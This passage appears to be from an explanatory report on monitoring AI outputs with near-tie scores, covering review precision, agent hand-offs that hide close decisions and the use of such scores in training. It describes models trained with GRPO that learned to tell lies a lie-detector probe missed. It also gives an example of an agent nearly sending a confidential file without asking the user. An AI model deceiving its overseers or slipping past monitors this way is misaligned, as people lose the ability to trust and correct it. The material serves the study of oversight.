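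Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, which inflates precision. The hypothetical flag selects 30% of harmful outputs and 0.94% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 97% on a test set that is half harmful, but 6% on real traffic. Researchers can correct for this by weighting harmful and harmless cases to match their frequencies in real traffic.

The results are also noisy because harmful outputs are rare. Finding 60 of 200 harmful outputs gives a 95% interval of 24% to 37% for the share found. The random check in the fourth step is even noisier, since a sample of 2,000 unselected outputs would contain only about three harmful ones.

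Methods that require the same number of reviews may need very different amounts of computing. Resampling all 100,000 outputs 20 times takes two million extra generations. An overseer could instead use logit margins to pick 5,000 candidates and resample only those 20 times each, which takes 100,000 extra generations. This saves money, but it misses any conflict in outputs whose final margin is wide.

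The flag should be tested with real reviewers because outputs that are close calls for a model may also be hard for people to judge. Kivlichan and colleagues assumed that moderators never make mistakes, but acknowledge that some texts may be unexpectedly hard to rate. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful near-ties that the flag selects, they stop 48 harmful outputs instead of 60. Knowing that the model nearly chose otherwise might also affect reviewers' judgments, so some of them should work without seeing the score.

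Extra computation can't easily replace a human reviewer. Taking a majority vote of several samples helps least when the options are closest. If a model refuses 55% of the time, the majority of five samples is a refusal only 59% of the time. In Gulati and Wunder's study, a majority vote of five new samples raised Llama's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.5% to 89.5%, but it also turned 28 correct answers into wrong ones.

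### Near-ties that disappear between agents

Many systems now pass work from one AI agent to another, and the second agent usually receives only the first one's decision. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a near-tie look the same as a confident choice, a result it calls confidence laundering.

Suppose one agent has to decide who should receive a confidential file. It assigns a probability of 0.52 to sending the file to an outside contractor and 0.48 to asking the user, so it tells a second agent to send the file to the contractor. The second agent writes the message and calls the email tool, assigning that call a probability of 0.99. A monitor that uses only the last step's probability would put this action near the bottom of the review queue, even though the important decision, whether to send the file to the contractor, was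 nearly a tie.

Shi and colleagues propose that when one agent passes its answer to another, it also passes on part of its internal state. In a small test, they measured Qwen-1.5B's uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. The internal states predicted this uncertainty better than the answer alone, a single score or a description in words did. Shi and colleagues also report that giving the next agent an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tried.

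The evidence for this fairly ambitious proposal is modest. The test measured uncertainty about factual questions and didn't involve harmful actions. Internal states are also hard for people to read and may not transfer between different models.

A simpler record could already help a reviewer if it contained the chosen option, the runner-up and both probabilities. The reviewer needs to see the runner-up because a split of 0.52 to 0.48 is alarming if the alternative was to ask permission, but trivial if it was to send the same file in a different format. The monitor could rank whole tasks by the closest decision that led to an action in each. It should leave out near-ties that affect only the wording.

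### When training uses the score

Using a near-tie score in training as well as in review, for instance by rewarding a model for making fewer close decisions, would be a mistake because the score does not depend on which side wins. A model at an exact tie between refusing and complying could earn the reward by moving to a margin of 5 in either direction.

Even a detector that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones can fail in training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe to detect lies in Llama-3.1-8B and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The score of 2 represents a reviewer who prefers a pleasant lie without knowing it is a lie.

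The results depended on the training method. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to a prompt and learns from their relative rewards. Models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their answers when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Models trained with DPO, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers, lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

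The GRPO models seem to have learned to tell lies that the probe missed. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a lie picked at random scores an average of 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*. At a detection rate of 57%, that is 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for honesty. Lying at random would therefore have scored less than honesty, yet the model trained with this probe lied 93% of the time, and almost all of its answers scored below the probe's threshold.

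Many of those answers still scored higher than honest ones, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms. Honesty was also more common when training kept the model closer to its starting point. When that constraint was very weak, the answers collapsed into a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods with less exploration, a strong constraint that keeps the model close to an honest one, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

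A near-tie score can influence training even if it isn't part of the reward. Cundy and Gleave note that just giving labellers an alarm is equivalent to their setup. If reviewers correct only the near-ties and developers train on those corrections, the model's confident harmful choices go uncorrected. The next version may then have fewer near-ties, so reviewers who rely on the flag will find less harm even if the model is no safer.

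To tell whether training has made harmful choices rarer or only made the model more confident in them, an overseer needs labels that don't depend on the near-tie flag. Random review alone would find too few harmful outputs, since a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two. A fixed set of held-out prompts and a text classifier that developers never use in training would give more data. If both still show as much harm after training but the flag catches less, the model has become more confident in its harmful choices.
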